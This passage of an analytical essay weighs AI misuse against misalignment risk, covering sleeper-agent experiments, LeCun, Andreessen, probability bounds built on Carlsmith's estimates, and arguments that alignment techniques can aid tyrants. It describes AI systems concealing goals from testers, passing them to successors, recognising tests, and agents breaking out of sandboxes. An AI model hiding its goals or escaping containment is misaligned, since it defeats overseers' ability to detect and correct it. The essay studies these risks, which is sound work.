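Davidson and colleagues support their fear of hidden loyalties by citing "sleeper agents", experimental systems that conceal their true goals until they can act on them. In the best-known experiment, researchers trained the hidden behaviour into the models on purpose. The experiment shows that a concealed goal can survive safety training, which is good evidence that somebody could plant a loyalty, but it is no evidence that ordinary training produces such a goal.

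A goal that nobody designed can also be harder to find. Someone who plants a loyalty leaves traces, such as doctored training data, odd code or an accomplice who talks, but an accidental goal leaves no such traces. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the model, which could expose a plot even if the model passed every test. Auditors looking for a planted loyalty also have a short list of people it might serve, whereas an accidental goal could be almost anything.

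A capable system might also hide a goal itself, as a designer would. If it has a goal of its own, understands that it is being tested and realises that its developers would remove the goal, it has a reason to hide it. It might even pass the goal on to a successor it helps to build. This answers the objection only for systems that already have such a goal and understand their situation this well, since in weaker systems neither a designer nor the system is hiding anything.

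The pessimists' inference is therefore mostly sound as a claim about detection. Anyone who thinks a planted loyalty could survive an audit shouldn't treat a clean audit as proof that a system has no bad goals. But the risk also depends on how often systems acquire hidden goals. If auditors miss half of all hidden goals and plotters plant loyalties in ten systems, about five get through. If training never produces a dangerous goal by accident, no accidental goals get through, however poor the auditors are. As with misuse, human ambition explains the planted goals but not the accidental ones, which need a separate explanation.

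Someone who fears coups does have to care about alignment in another way. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Such a model would have to disobey the person in charge of it if that person were plotting the coup, so intent alignment isn't enough. One participant in the discussion sees this as a continuation of training Claude not to help anyone build a bomb. But as models get smarter and have to resist cleverer attempts to subvert them, he thinks the training increasingly amounts to giving them values, which he considers ultimately unsafe unless developers get better at it. Another participant prefers intent alignment because people can adjust it, while a system with terrible values might lock those values in permanently.

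Someone who fears AI-enabled coups but thinks alignment is a fake problem faces a difficulty whether AI systems always obey or can sometimes refuse. Obedient systems will obey a tyrant, and systems that refuse him need values that somebody has to get right. This doesn't mean developers will probably fail, but it would be strange to want models that can refuse a president without caring what else they might refuse.

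### LeCun's fear of a few companies

Yann LeCun, who now runs the start-up AMI Labs, holds one of the more defensible versions of the selective view, because the concentration of power he fears is modest. He expects people to do nearly everything online through AI assistants, and he objects to a small number of them controlling "the entire digital diet of every citizen" (Analytics India Magazine, *AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees*). In January 2026 he made the same point about assistants "under the proprietary control of a handful of companies", whether American or Chinese (CFA Institute, 2026).

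He argues in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* that every model has a bias, as every newspaper does, so people need many assistants to choose from. Without them, he says, "Democracy is in big trouble." He wants developers to share open models that others can build on. He also thinks warnings about extinction help bring about the monopoly he fears, by giving corporate lobbyists arguments for regulation that only a few companies could survive. The Decoder reports that he considers control by those companies the real AI disaster.

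None of this requires an AI system that could overpower anyone, so LeCun can warn about companies and reject the risk of AI takeover without contradicting himself. He has several reasons for rejecting it, and they don't all apply to the same systems.

One is that large language models, the technology behind today's AI assistants, are too limited to endanger humanity. He told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that they aren't a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He prefers an architecture called JEPA. A language model learns mainly to predict the next word, while JEPA is meant to build an internal representation of the world and predict how it will change.

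If that works, the limits of language models will not protect us for long. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a session in which LeCun was optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably through a different architecture. His case for safety then depends on how engineers would build it. He expects future systems to pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails, which would make them "safe by construction". He compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have made small.

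This is a serious answer to part of the pessimists' case. If engineers could write the objective and limits directly into a system, they would have less reason to worry about the goals that training produces. But they would still face Bengio's problem of a system that looks for a convenient reading of its limits. The comparison with aircraft leaves this problem out, since aircraft don't look for ways around their specifications. Nobody has yet shown, either, that guardrails of this kind work at human-level ability.

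LeCun also argues that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not intelligence, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026). He is probably right that intelligence alone doesn't make anything want to rule. But MIRI's argument about resources and shutdown assumes no such urge, only a goal that is easier to reach with more resources and no interruptions.

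His response to the Hugging Face attack is less convincing. In Forlini's (2026) interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames OpenAI's "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, which were meant to isolate the agents. The sandboxes clearly failed, but OpenAI hadn't asked for a break-in. A better sandbox would have contained the behaviour without changing what the agents were inclined to do.

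### Andreessen, Patel and the fear of China

Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* flatly dismisses the risk of extinction but calls Chinese dominance in AI the "single greatest risk". He argues that AI "doesn't have goals" and can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he compares it to a toaster, which won't decide to burn the house down. He fears Chinese dominance because he believes that China's government sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to export that control through channels including 5G networks, development loans and apps such as TikTok.

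He also opposes concentration at home. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* reports that he wants governments not to protect a cartel of big AI companies on the basis of false claims about risk. To counter China, he wants private companies, scientists and governments to drive American and Western AI to "absolute global dominance". He ends with "We win, they lose", according to Fortune (2023).

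How much this commits him to depends on what he expects Chinese AI to do. Censorship, surveillance and slanted apps would concentrate power only modestly, even on a global scale, and human officials could run all of them. If he means that AI will decide which country rules the world, he attributes great power to it. By June 2025 he was comparing the race with China to the Cold War, according to Cointelegraph (2025). The comparison suggests he sees very high stakes, though a country can also gain influence by selling technology that others depend on.

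Even on the stronger reading, Andreessen has an answer to the charge of contradiction, because he denies that AI can have goals, not that it will be powerful. But a system can pursue an end in the relevant sense without being alive, as a coding agent can and a toaster can't. Any AI that a government trusted with the command and control he fears would have to be good at this. He could reply that AI will pursue only the goals people give it. That is a sensible position to argue for, but it is a claim about how well developers can control their systems, and the difference between living things and machines doesn't establish it.

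In *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees with much of Andreessen's essay, including that it would be really bad for China to outpace America in AI. But he objects that Andreessen dismisses the possibility that people will fail to control AI models, especially at human level and beyond, without engaging with the reasons for expecting it. They disagree about whether control is likely to fail, and a victory for either country wouldn't settle that.

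Andreessen has since offered a reason that doesn't depend on whether AI is alive. His firm, a16z, summarises his view in *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026): both utopians and doomers expect change to come too fast, because a world of eight billion people is messy. This is a better argument against an early AI takeover than the toaster comparison. But it also applies to China, whose government would have to deploy its AI in the same messy world. Andreessen can't consistently expect that messiness to slow down machines while assuming it will hardly delay Beijing.

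## What accepting one risk implies about the probability of another

Andreessen applies a double standard about a messy world, but he doesn't contradict himself, because both of his expectations could turn out to be right. Someone who accepts some AI risks and rejects others can likewise pass one test of coherence (logical consistency, probability or equal standards of evidence) and fail another.

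### Why there is no contradiction

In a story by Noah Smith, a teenager asks an AI model for a virus, and the model does only what he tells it to do. Misuse like this could be catastrophic even if no AI system ever did serious harm unasked, so a person can accept the risk of misuse and reject the risk of misalignment without contradiction.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also distinguish misuse from misalignment, because misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended and can do severe harm through a system with little autonomy. They add that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the other steps. Reducing the risk of misalignment may even increase the risk of misuse, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligned AI would itself create a substantial risk of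 catastrophic misuse.

A contradiction arises only when someone's reason for rejecting misalignment denies something that misuse requires, such as AI's ability to design a virus.

### How a concession limits other beliefs

Let U be catastrophic misuse by some date, M catastrophic misalignment by the same date, and C the arrival of AI capable enough for both. P(U) is the probability of U, and P(M given C) is the probability of M if C happens.

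Misuse on this scale can't happen without the capability, so the capability must be at least as probable as the misuse:

P(C) ≥ P(U)

Misalignment can't be catastrophic without the capability either. Its probability is therefore the chance that the capability arrives, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe once it has:

P(M) = P(C) × P(M given C)

Dividing by P(C) gives P(M given C) = P(M) / P(C). Since P(U) is no larger than P(C), putting it in the denominator can only raise the result or leave it unchanged:

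P(M given C) ≤ P(M) / P(U)

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% from misuse and 0.1% from misalignment (the figures are invented). They must then accept at least a 10% chance that AI becomes capable enough for a catastrophe. Since 0.1% is one hundredth of 10%, they must also hold that, if AI becomes that capable, there is at most a 1% chance that misalignment causes a catastrophe.

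The true figure is usually lower, because few people think capable AI would make catastrophic misuse certain. If the person thinks such AI has a 50% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of leading to catastrophic misuse if it does, their estimate for misuse is still 10%. But their 0.1% for misalignment now implies a 0.2% chance given C.

The formula sets an upper limit on one probability, but it doesn't require anyone to think misalignment is likely. Someone who gives misalignment zero probability satisfies it, though they have to be very sure that capable AI will be safe. Whether that confidence is justified is a separate question.

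In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimates the risk by 2070 in six steps. He considers AI systems that can plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy.

| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% |
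| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some seek power against people's wishes and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which drastically worsens humanity's future | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six steps gives about 5%, though in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two steps, which correspond roughly to C, multiply to 52%. The other four multiply to about 10%, so the person in the example puts the danger from capable AI at no more than a tenth of what Carlsmith's figures imply. That is a real disagreement, but Carlsmith wants readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the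 overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### When misalignment needs more capable AI

The derivation uses a single capability for both catastrophes. But a system that can help a terrorist design a virus may be far from able to overpower humanity. Suppose the person thinks that misalignment can be catastrophic only at a higher capability, that this capability has a 2% chance of arriving, and that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives 0.1% again, which is consistent with the 10% for misuse.

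The ceiling still holds, since AI that has reached the higher level has also passed the lower one. If the lower level has a 10% chance of arriving, the higher level follows in one case out of five, so a 5% chance of catastrophe at the higher level adds up to a 1% chance once the lower level has arrived. But most of the reassurance now comes from doubt about how far AI will advance. The person gives the most capable systems a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, half of what Carlsmith's figures imply.

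This is the best way for someone with the selective view to keep both estimates, if they have evidence for the higher threshold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that experts don't agree on what level or combination of capabilities loss of control would require, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also finds no clear consensus on the critical thresholds. So neither a pessimist who disputes the 2% estimate nor someone who defends it can appeal to settled science.

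Redwood Research's rough figures are 0.25% for AI that speeds up AI research threefold and 5% for a tenfold speed-up, so whether the relevant figure is below the 1% ceiling depends on which level catastrophic misuse requires.

A fair comparison of misuse and misalignment also has to use the same size of harm for both. If "catastrophic misuse" means a million deaths and "catastrophic misalignment" means extinction, it is unsurprising that misalignment requires more capable AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an argument for extinction has to explain why people scattered across the world, in very different circumstances, would all die.

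### Propensity and defences

Even when the capability exists, a misaligned system has to attempt something catastrophic, and people have to fail to stop it:

P(M given C) = P(attempt given C) × P(defences fail given C and an attempt)

The first factor is propensity. If the person assigns each factor a probability of 10%, the product is 1%, so they can meet the ceiling without extreme confidence about either one.

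The usual replies to pessimists dispute different parts of this, and some of them also make misuse less likely.

| Reply | What it disputes | What it does to misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI won't be able to overpower people for a long time | Capability | Nothing, if misuse needs much less capable AI |
| AI has no goals of its own | Propensity | Nothing |
| Intelligence doesn't bring an urge to dominate | Propensity | Nothing |
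| People can switch off a system that misbehaves | Defences | Helps, except against a criminal with his own copy |
| The world is too messy for sudden change | Capability and defences | Slows it down as well |

Replies about propensity suit the selective view best, because they leave the fear of terrorists untouched.

The most developed reply about propensity concerns instrumental convergence, the thesis behind MIRI's claim that systems with very different goals would all seek resources and try to stay in operation. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of this thesis, and that its leading defences, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, don't establish it. This is plausible, since more money could be useful to a system that wouldn't disempower humanity to get it. If Thorstad is right,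 pessimists lose a reason for thinking the propensity is high. But the thesis could still be true, and his argument doesn't by itself bring the propensity down to 10% or any other figure.

### Low estimates that are too easy to reach

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can produce a small number that no one has good reason to believe. Five steps at 40% each come to about 1%, so a sceptic who is unsure about every step can stay within the ceiling just by listing enough of them.

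Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the danger with the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in August 2015. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than Silver thought, so his chance of passing the fifth should go up.

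The same applies to defences against AI. Any estimate of their chance of failing has to assume that capable systems are trying to get past them. In that case, developers have already failed to give the systems good aims, or failed to notice that they hadn't, so the defences are probably worse than they look today.

A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same end. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds together the probabilities of two routes to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In one, a misaligned AI takes over. In the other, the AI that takes over is well aligned but not corrigible, meaning that people can't correct it. Counting only the first gives too low a total.

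Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can still be reasonable. Carlsmith warns that using very few steps can hide how many conditions an event requires, and some events do require many. He also tried the calculation with three steps instead of six and still got about 5%.

An estimate may also be too low because the argument behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an argument for a tiny risk gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. With X as the disaster and A as the argument being sound, the full probability is:

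P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A report might put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

Suppose someone argues that AI can't have goals, and that catastrophic misalignment is therefore impossible. If they are 90% sure of the argument, and would accept Carlsmith's 10%, given capable AI, if it failed, their probability given C is 10% of 10%, or 1%. That just meets the ceiling in the first example. To reach the 0.2% in the second, they would have to be 98% sure. People are 90% sure of plenty of things, but that is already bold for an argument about technology that nobody has built yet, and 98% is much harder to defend.

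A second argument for accepting a risk helps if it would still hold when the first one failed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who expect AI systems to be tools without goals also tend to think people can always turn them off. The first belief is about propensity and the second is about defences, but they may well fail together if both come from picturing AI as a tool. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted responded, so the survey is a rough guide to what experts in general believe.

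### The same evidence for both risks

A person's probabilities can be consistent with each other even if the person weighed the evidence unfairly. The essay in Breakthrough Journal treats catastrophic misuse as a real risk but dismisses misalignment, partly on the grounds that there is "no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment" in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. It says every high-profile incident involved models in training, in settings that developers had designed to test the models' limits.

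By that standard, the case for AI-enabled bioterrorism is also weak, because nobody has carried out such an attack with any model. If tests of what a model does unasked don't count as evidence, it is hard to see why tests of what it could do for a terrorist should. The essayists could reply that people have long used other tools to kill, whereas tools haven't acted on their own. That would be a relevant difference, but it is an argument from history and needs its own support.

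The essay does apply equal standards well when it discusses a 2025 study of extinction scenarios by the think tank RAND. As the essay describes it, the study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, yet found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly making potent greenhouse gases on a massive scale. The essayists ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't use it to make more warheads. Pessimists should be as willing to answer this kind of question as they are to ask it.

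Weak evidence should be treated the same way whether it is cited for a low probability or a high one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews tests of the properties that loss of control would require and rates its plausibility as weak. The review attributes this rating to the immaturity of the tests and says it doesn't show that the risk is low. The tests therefore can't prove safety or justify a high probability of loss of control.

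A person can apply the same standards of evidence to both risks and still reach very different estimates of their probability, for example because they find more evidence for misuse.

### Acting on small, unreliable probabilities

Pessimists often ask only that people take misalignment seriously, and a 0.1% risk may be enough to justify that. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species, based on the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in 10 million flights. A 0.1% risk is 10,000 times that limit.

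Comparing expected deaths gives a similar result. A 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average, the same as a 10% chance of a plague that kills 80 million. Someone who thinks misalignment is a hundred times less likely than misuse might therefore have as much reason to worry about it. Many of the experts in Field's survey seem to combine doubt with concern in this way. Of those surveyed, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

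Some people argue that human failings are the real danger and deserve attention instead of AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) objects that this gives no reason to work on only one of the two, especially if humanity would get only one chance to deal with superintelligence.

A more serious objection is that nobody knows whether the figure is 0.1% or far smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a tested theory to work from, so their estimates are guesses. The paper cites a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts still said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close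 to zero.

A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence that their estimates of risks this small are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule, and around a trillion with another.

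Narayanan and Kapoor worry that even a bad guess about the probability could greatly affect policy, because the stakes are so high. A government that believed in a 1% risk to billions of lives could justify stopping AI development altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions has to justify their probability estimates. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

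This is a good reason not to ban anything based on an estimate of 0.1%. But it doesn't show that the risk from misalignment is low, and it doesn't favour the selective view, since the 10% estimate for an AI-designed plague is also largely a guess. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk.

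Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions. Both can be right because they have different decisions in mind. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Funding research on misalignment is more like admitting a patient with chest pains, so a small, uncertain probability is enough to justify it. Halting AI development would demand large sacrifices from people who may reasonably disagree, so it needs much better evidence.

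Someone who thinks AI will never be very capable can dismiss both catastrophic misuse and catastrophic misalignment for that reason. Someone who accepts a 10% chance of catastrophic misuse can still consider misalignment unlikely, but needs a different reason. They could argue that AI would have to be more capable to cause a catastrophe on its own than to help a person cause one, that it is unlikely to try, or that strong defences would stop it. Pessimists about misalignment would still have to show that the reason given is a bad one.

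## Whether fearing misuse assumes that alignment succeeds

A dictator has no use for a robot army that ignores his orders, and a terrorist can't do much with a model that designs something other than the virus he asked for. Both gain from AI only if it obeys them. Someone who fears such misuse may therefore be assuming that developers will manage to align AI, which pessimists doubt. In that case, a person who is very worried about misuse should be less worried about misalignment, not more worried, as pessimists infer.

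Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that success at alignment would itself be dangerous. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present his argument, a completely aligned system would by definition try to do what its operators want, "whatever that is". A few people with a monopoly on such superintelligent systems might have far more power than any existing technology can give them.

### Two dangers from one machine

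Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present misalignment and misuse as a dilemma. A superintelligence whose goals differ from its designers' may take control of the world, while one that does what people want may let some of them take control instead. They assume that the system pursues goals and could dominate humanity if it tried, and they think both dangers are severe.

Their case for takeover relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that nearly any goal gives a system reason to seek power. They consider an objection from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin that a moderate amount of power usually serves a goal well enough, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. They answer that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to humans, and that the benefits depend on the goal. Someone who wants to have fun tonight doesn't need vast power, but a system that aims to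 maximise pleasure, with no limit of time or place, could always use more resources. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with such open-ended goals.

Training might also produce a set of habits, each triggered by certain situations, and no overall goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system this capable should be able to plan, and that its habits could include seeking power if that was useful during training. This is plausible, but it shows only that such a system might seek power. They concede that systems with such habits, or with limited goals, may be less inclined to seek extreme power, so a system could be misaligned without being very likely to take over.

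Whether obedience is dangerous depends on who gives the orders. A system that serves one man threatens everyone else, but one that served every being with moral claims would leave nobody outside the group for it to wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore reject the idea that alignment leads to misuse by definition. They don't find this very comforting in practice, because somebody could retrain even a system like that to serve himself. (It is also hard to say what serving everyone would mean when people want incompatible things.)

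Alignment comes in degrees. A tyrant needs his systems to follow him for decades, even when he changes his mind, while a terrorist may need help only once. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that partial alignment could bring both dangers, with a system obedient enough to commit one catastrophic act for somebody but not obedient enough to rule out a takeover. The argument against the pessimists is therefore much stronger for tyrants than for terrorists, since someone who fears an AI-designed plague has assumed only that a model will do what a stranger asks once.

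If someone has to jailbreak a model before misusing it, he succeeds because the developer failed to train the model to refuse such requests reliably. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that no leading company has managed to prevent misuse, and that a tiny amount of further training can undo a model's safety training, which makes that training look like a "shallow behavioral gloss". Anyone who fears terrorists for this reason agrees with pessimists that developers can't reliably make a model behave as they intend.

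### Which alignment techniques make misuse easier

The trade-off might still appear in the techniques that developers actually use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine several and conclude that some influential ones probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they call the matter speculative.

The most common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the original model to produce answers that score well. In a variant called constitutional AI, the feedback comes from a language model instead of people. Developers usually want the trained model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims can conflict. A helpful, honest model is more useful to a poisoner as well as to a pharmacist, while training for harmlessness works against this.

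Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a model without enough training in helpfulness or honesty would arguably be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless. Training on feedback also works the same way whatever the feedback rewards, so a criminal who can train the model further can reward it for cruelty. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

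Representation engineering changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activity. Researchers find the pattern of activity that corresponds to honesty, for example, and insert it to make the model more honest, or insert the opposite pattern to make it more dishonest. This requires access to the model's internal workings, so for now only its designers can do it, unless somebody steals the model or the company publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

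Corrigibility has a similar drawback. Safety researchers want to be able to correct a system's goal if it turns out to be bad, but a system that accepts a new goal from its developers may also accept one from whoever takes over their offices.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness, a system's ability to behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, including when a user tries to trick it. Robustness would make jailbreaks harder, and they see no direct way for it to help a criminal. However, a perfectly robust system with a bad goal would also resist attempts to redirect it. They also recommend work on AI control, which aims to keep systems safe even if they are deliberately working against their developers. Control doesn't require perfecting a system's obedience, so it gives a would-be tyrant less to exploit.

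Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that making AI less agentic would reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse. Their reason is that a superintelligent agent that wanted to resist misuse would probably succeed, whereas a tool can't refuse anyone. Bengio's proposal to build non-agentic AI first has this drawback. The trade-off may not apply to weaker systems, because attackers have more ways to compromise today's agents than chatbots.

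Measures outside the laboratory have fewer of these drawbacks. If companies and countries raced less, they would have more time to prevent both kinds of catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also favour independent risk assessments before release and clearer liability for harm. Open release is an exception. It gives more people the chance to misuse a model, but it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from collecting in a few companies. All this weakens the claim that the two risks compete. Certain techniques do trade one risk off against the other, but a government that slowed down a reckless race would probably reduce both.

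### Whether alignment could do more harm than good

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't want developers to give up on alignment, because it may still prevent more harm than it causes. Yum (2024) is less sure. In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, he discusses a proposal from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's (2023) *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. A language agent uses a language model to think, and stores its goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary sentences that people can read.

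Yum describes an experiment that shows the problem the proposal is meant to fix. Researchers trained an AI system to open chests with keys, in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests, it kept hoarding keys, as if collecting them were the purpose of the game. A language agent told to open chests would presumably understand that it needed only a few keys.

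Yum accepts that language agents would make alignment easier, but points out that they would also make alignment easier for criminals and rogue states. A group that wanted a bioweapon might hesitate to rely on an AI system for fear of an error. The group might go ahead if it could read the system's plans, or believed it could.

He then argues that the harm would probably outweigh the benefits. A bioweapon could cause extinction, which is irreversible, while no benefit on his list would guarantee humanity's survival. Criminals can also move faster, since a system for detecting cancer must be tested and approved and a system for fraud doesn't have to be. He adds that misaligned AI is often fairly harmless. One of his examples is a program that was supposed to write Christmas carols and wrote nonsense.

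Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that we should instead compare how much an alignment technique changes the probability of each outcome. Better surveillance and better cancer detection will arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment, so they shouldn't count for or against it. Yum also leaves a misalignment catastrophe off his list of bad outcomes, although preventing one is the main reason for wanting language agents. To show that alignment is harmful overall, Yum would have to show that it adds more expected harm through misuse than it removes by preventing misalignment.

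Kirk-Giannini is right about this. The carol program is harmless because it is weak, and a program that weak wouldn't be much use to a terrorist either. A fair comparison would be between a powerful system that obeys a terrorist and an equally powerful one that obeys nobody. But Kirk-Giannini doesn't show that alignment is better on balance. He agrees that there may be difficult trade-offs, and neither he nor Yum estimates their size.

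### A model with invented figures

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let *a* be the chance that alignment succeeds, meaning that powerful AI does what the people in charge of it want. Suppose that if it succeeds, there is a 20% chance that somebody uses AI to seize power and no chance of AI takeover. If alignment fails, suppose the chance of a human power grab is 5%, since a plotter might still get enough help from unreliable systems and human supporters, and the chance of AI takeover is 30%. Then:

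P(power grab) = 20% × *a* + 5% × (1 − *a*)

P(AI takeover) = 0% × *a* + 30% × (1 − *a*)

If alignment has a 90% chance of success, the chance of a power grab is 18.5% (18% from cases where alignment succeeds and 0.5% from cases where it fails), and the chance of an AI takeover is 3%. If alignment has a 50% chance of success, the chance of a power grab falls to 12.5% and the chance of a takeover rises to 15%. So a person who becomes more confident about alignment should worry more about a power grab and less about a takeover, as the argument against the pessimists requires.

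The model also shows when Yum would be right. Raising *a* by ten percentage points raises the chance of a power grab by 1.5 points and lowers the chance of takeover by 3, so better alignment makes the world safer overall if the two outcomes are equally bad. If failed alignment led to takeover only 10% of the time, the same improvement would lower the chance of takeover by 1 point and do more harm than good. The break-even figure is 15%, though it would be lower for someone who thinks extinction is worse than dictatorship, because each takeover that alignment prevents would then count for more.

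So far the model has held AI's capability fixed. Suppose that weaker AI makes each of these catastrophes a fifth as likely:

| | 90% chance that alignment succeeds | 50% chance that alignment succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker AI | Power grab 3.7%, takeover 0.6% | Power grab 2.5%, takeover 3% |
| More powerful AI | Power grab 18.5%, takeover 3% | Power grab 12.5%, takeover 15% |

The two risks move in opposite directions across each row, but both rise fivefold down each column. How a person should change their estimate of takeover therefore depends on why they now think a power grab is more likely. Someone who raises their estimate of a power grab from 12.5% to 18.5% because alignment research is going well should cut their estimate of takeover from 15% to 3%. Someone who raises it from 3.7% to 18.5% because AI is turning out more powerful than they expected should raise their estimate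 of takeover from 0.6% to 3%.

In these figures, capability affects the chance of a power grab much more than alignment does. More powerful AI makes a power grab five times as likely, while raising the chance of alignment from 50% to 90% makes it only about 1.5 times as likely. Even if a power grab were impossible without alignment, that increase would make it only 1.8 times as likely. So if someone greatly fears a power grab, that is strong evidence that they expect powerful AI, but rather weak evidence that they expect it to be aligned.

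The exception is someone who thinks alignment is almost hopeless. If *a* is 5%, the chance of a power grab is under 6% even with the more powerful AI, and most of that comes from cases where alignment has failed. Someone this pessimistic can't consistently use the fear of a superintelligent dictatorship to win people over. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the inconsistency because they think a terrorist who built a superintelligence would die along with everyone else.

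### Obedience that doesn't last

Pessimists can also question whether a single figure for alignment makes sense. AI might obey people at one level of capability but not at a higher one, perhaps because it has learned to recognise tests or because people can no longer check its work. In the table, this would mean moving from weaker AI with a 90% chance of alignment to more powerful AI with a 50% chance. The chance of a power grab would rise from 3.7% to 12.5%, and the chance of takeover from 0.6% to 15%.

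On this view, someone who fears misuse assumes only that AI will obey criminals and tyrants while it is weak enough to control. They could expect a dictator to seize a country with obedient AI systems, then lose it to disobedient ones a decade later. But if alignment techniques improve as fast as capabilities do, the dictator will stay in power. Pessimists therefore need a reason, separate from the fear of misuse, to expect obedience to fail.

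A would-be tyrant may also be wrong about how obedient his AI is. He would attempt a coup because he believes it will obey, and he may have no good way to check. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he makes the attempt, whether or not his systems are loyal. If alignment has a 50% chance of success, there is a 10% chance that he attempts a coup with loyal systems, and a 10% chance that he gives weapons and authority to systems with other goals. Those systems won't necessarily take over, but he will have made it much easier for them.

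Yum similarly says that the mere perception of easy alignment could embolden malicious people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention that alignment techniques might work fairly well but not reliably, giving people a false sense of safety that makes them careless. Someone who fears attempted coups therefore makes only the seemingly modest assumption that some ambitious people will think alignment has succeeded, whether or not it has.

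People with better intentions could make the same mistake. A government that believes AI will obey whoever builds it, and fears what a rival would do with it, has a strong reason to build it first. The rival reasons the same way, and the resulting race leaves both less time to find out whether the AI obeys anyone. Fear of misuse can therefore increase the risk of misalignment, though a person who considers alignment easy will see only the danger of losing the race.

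### Nielsen on power in anyone's hands

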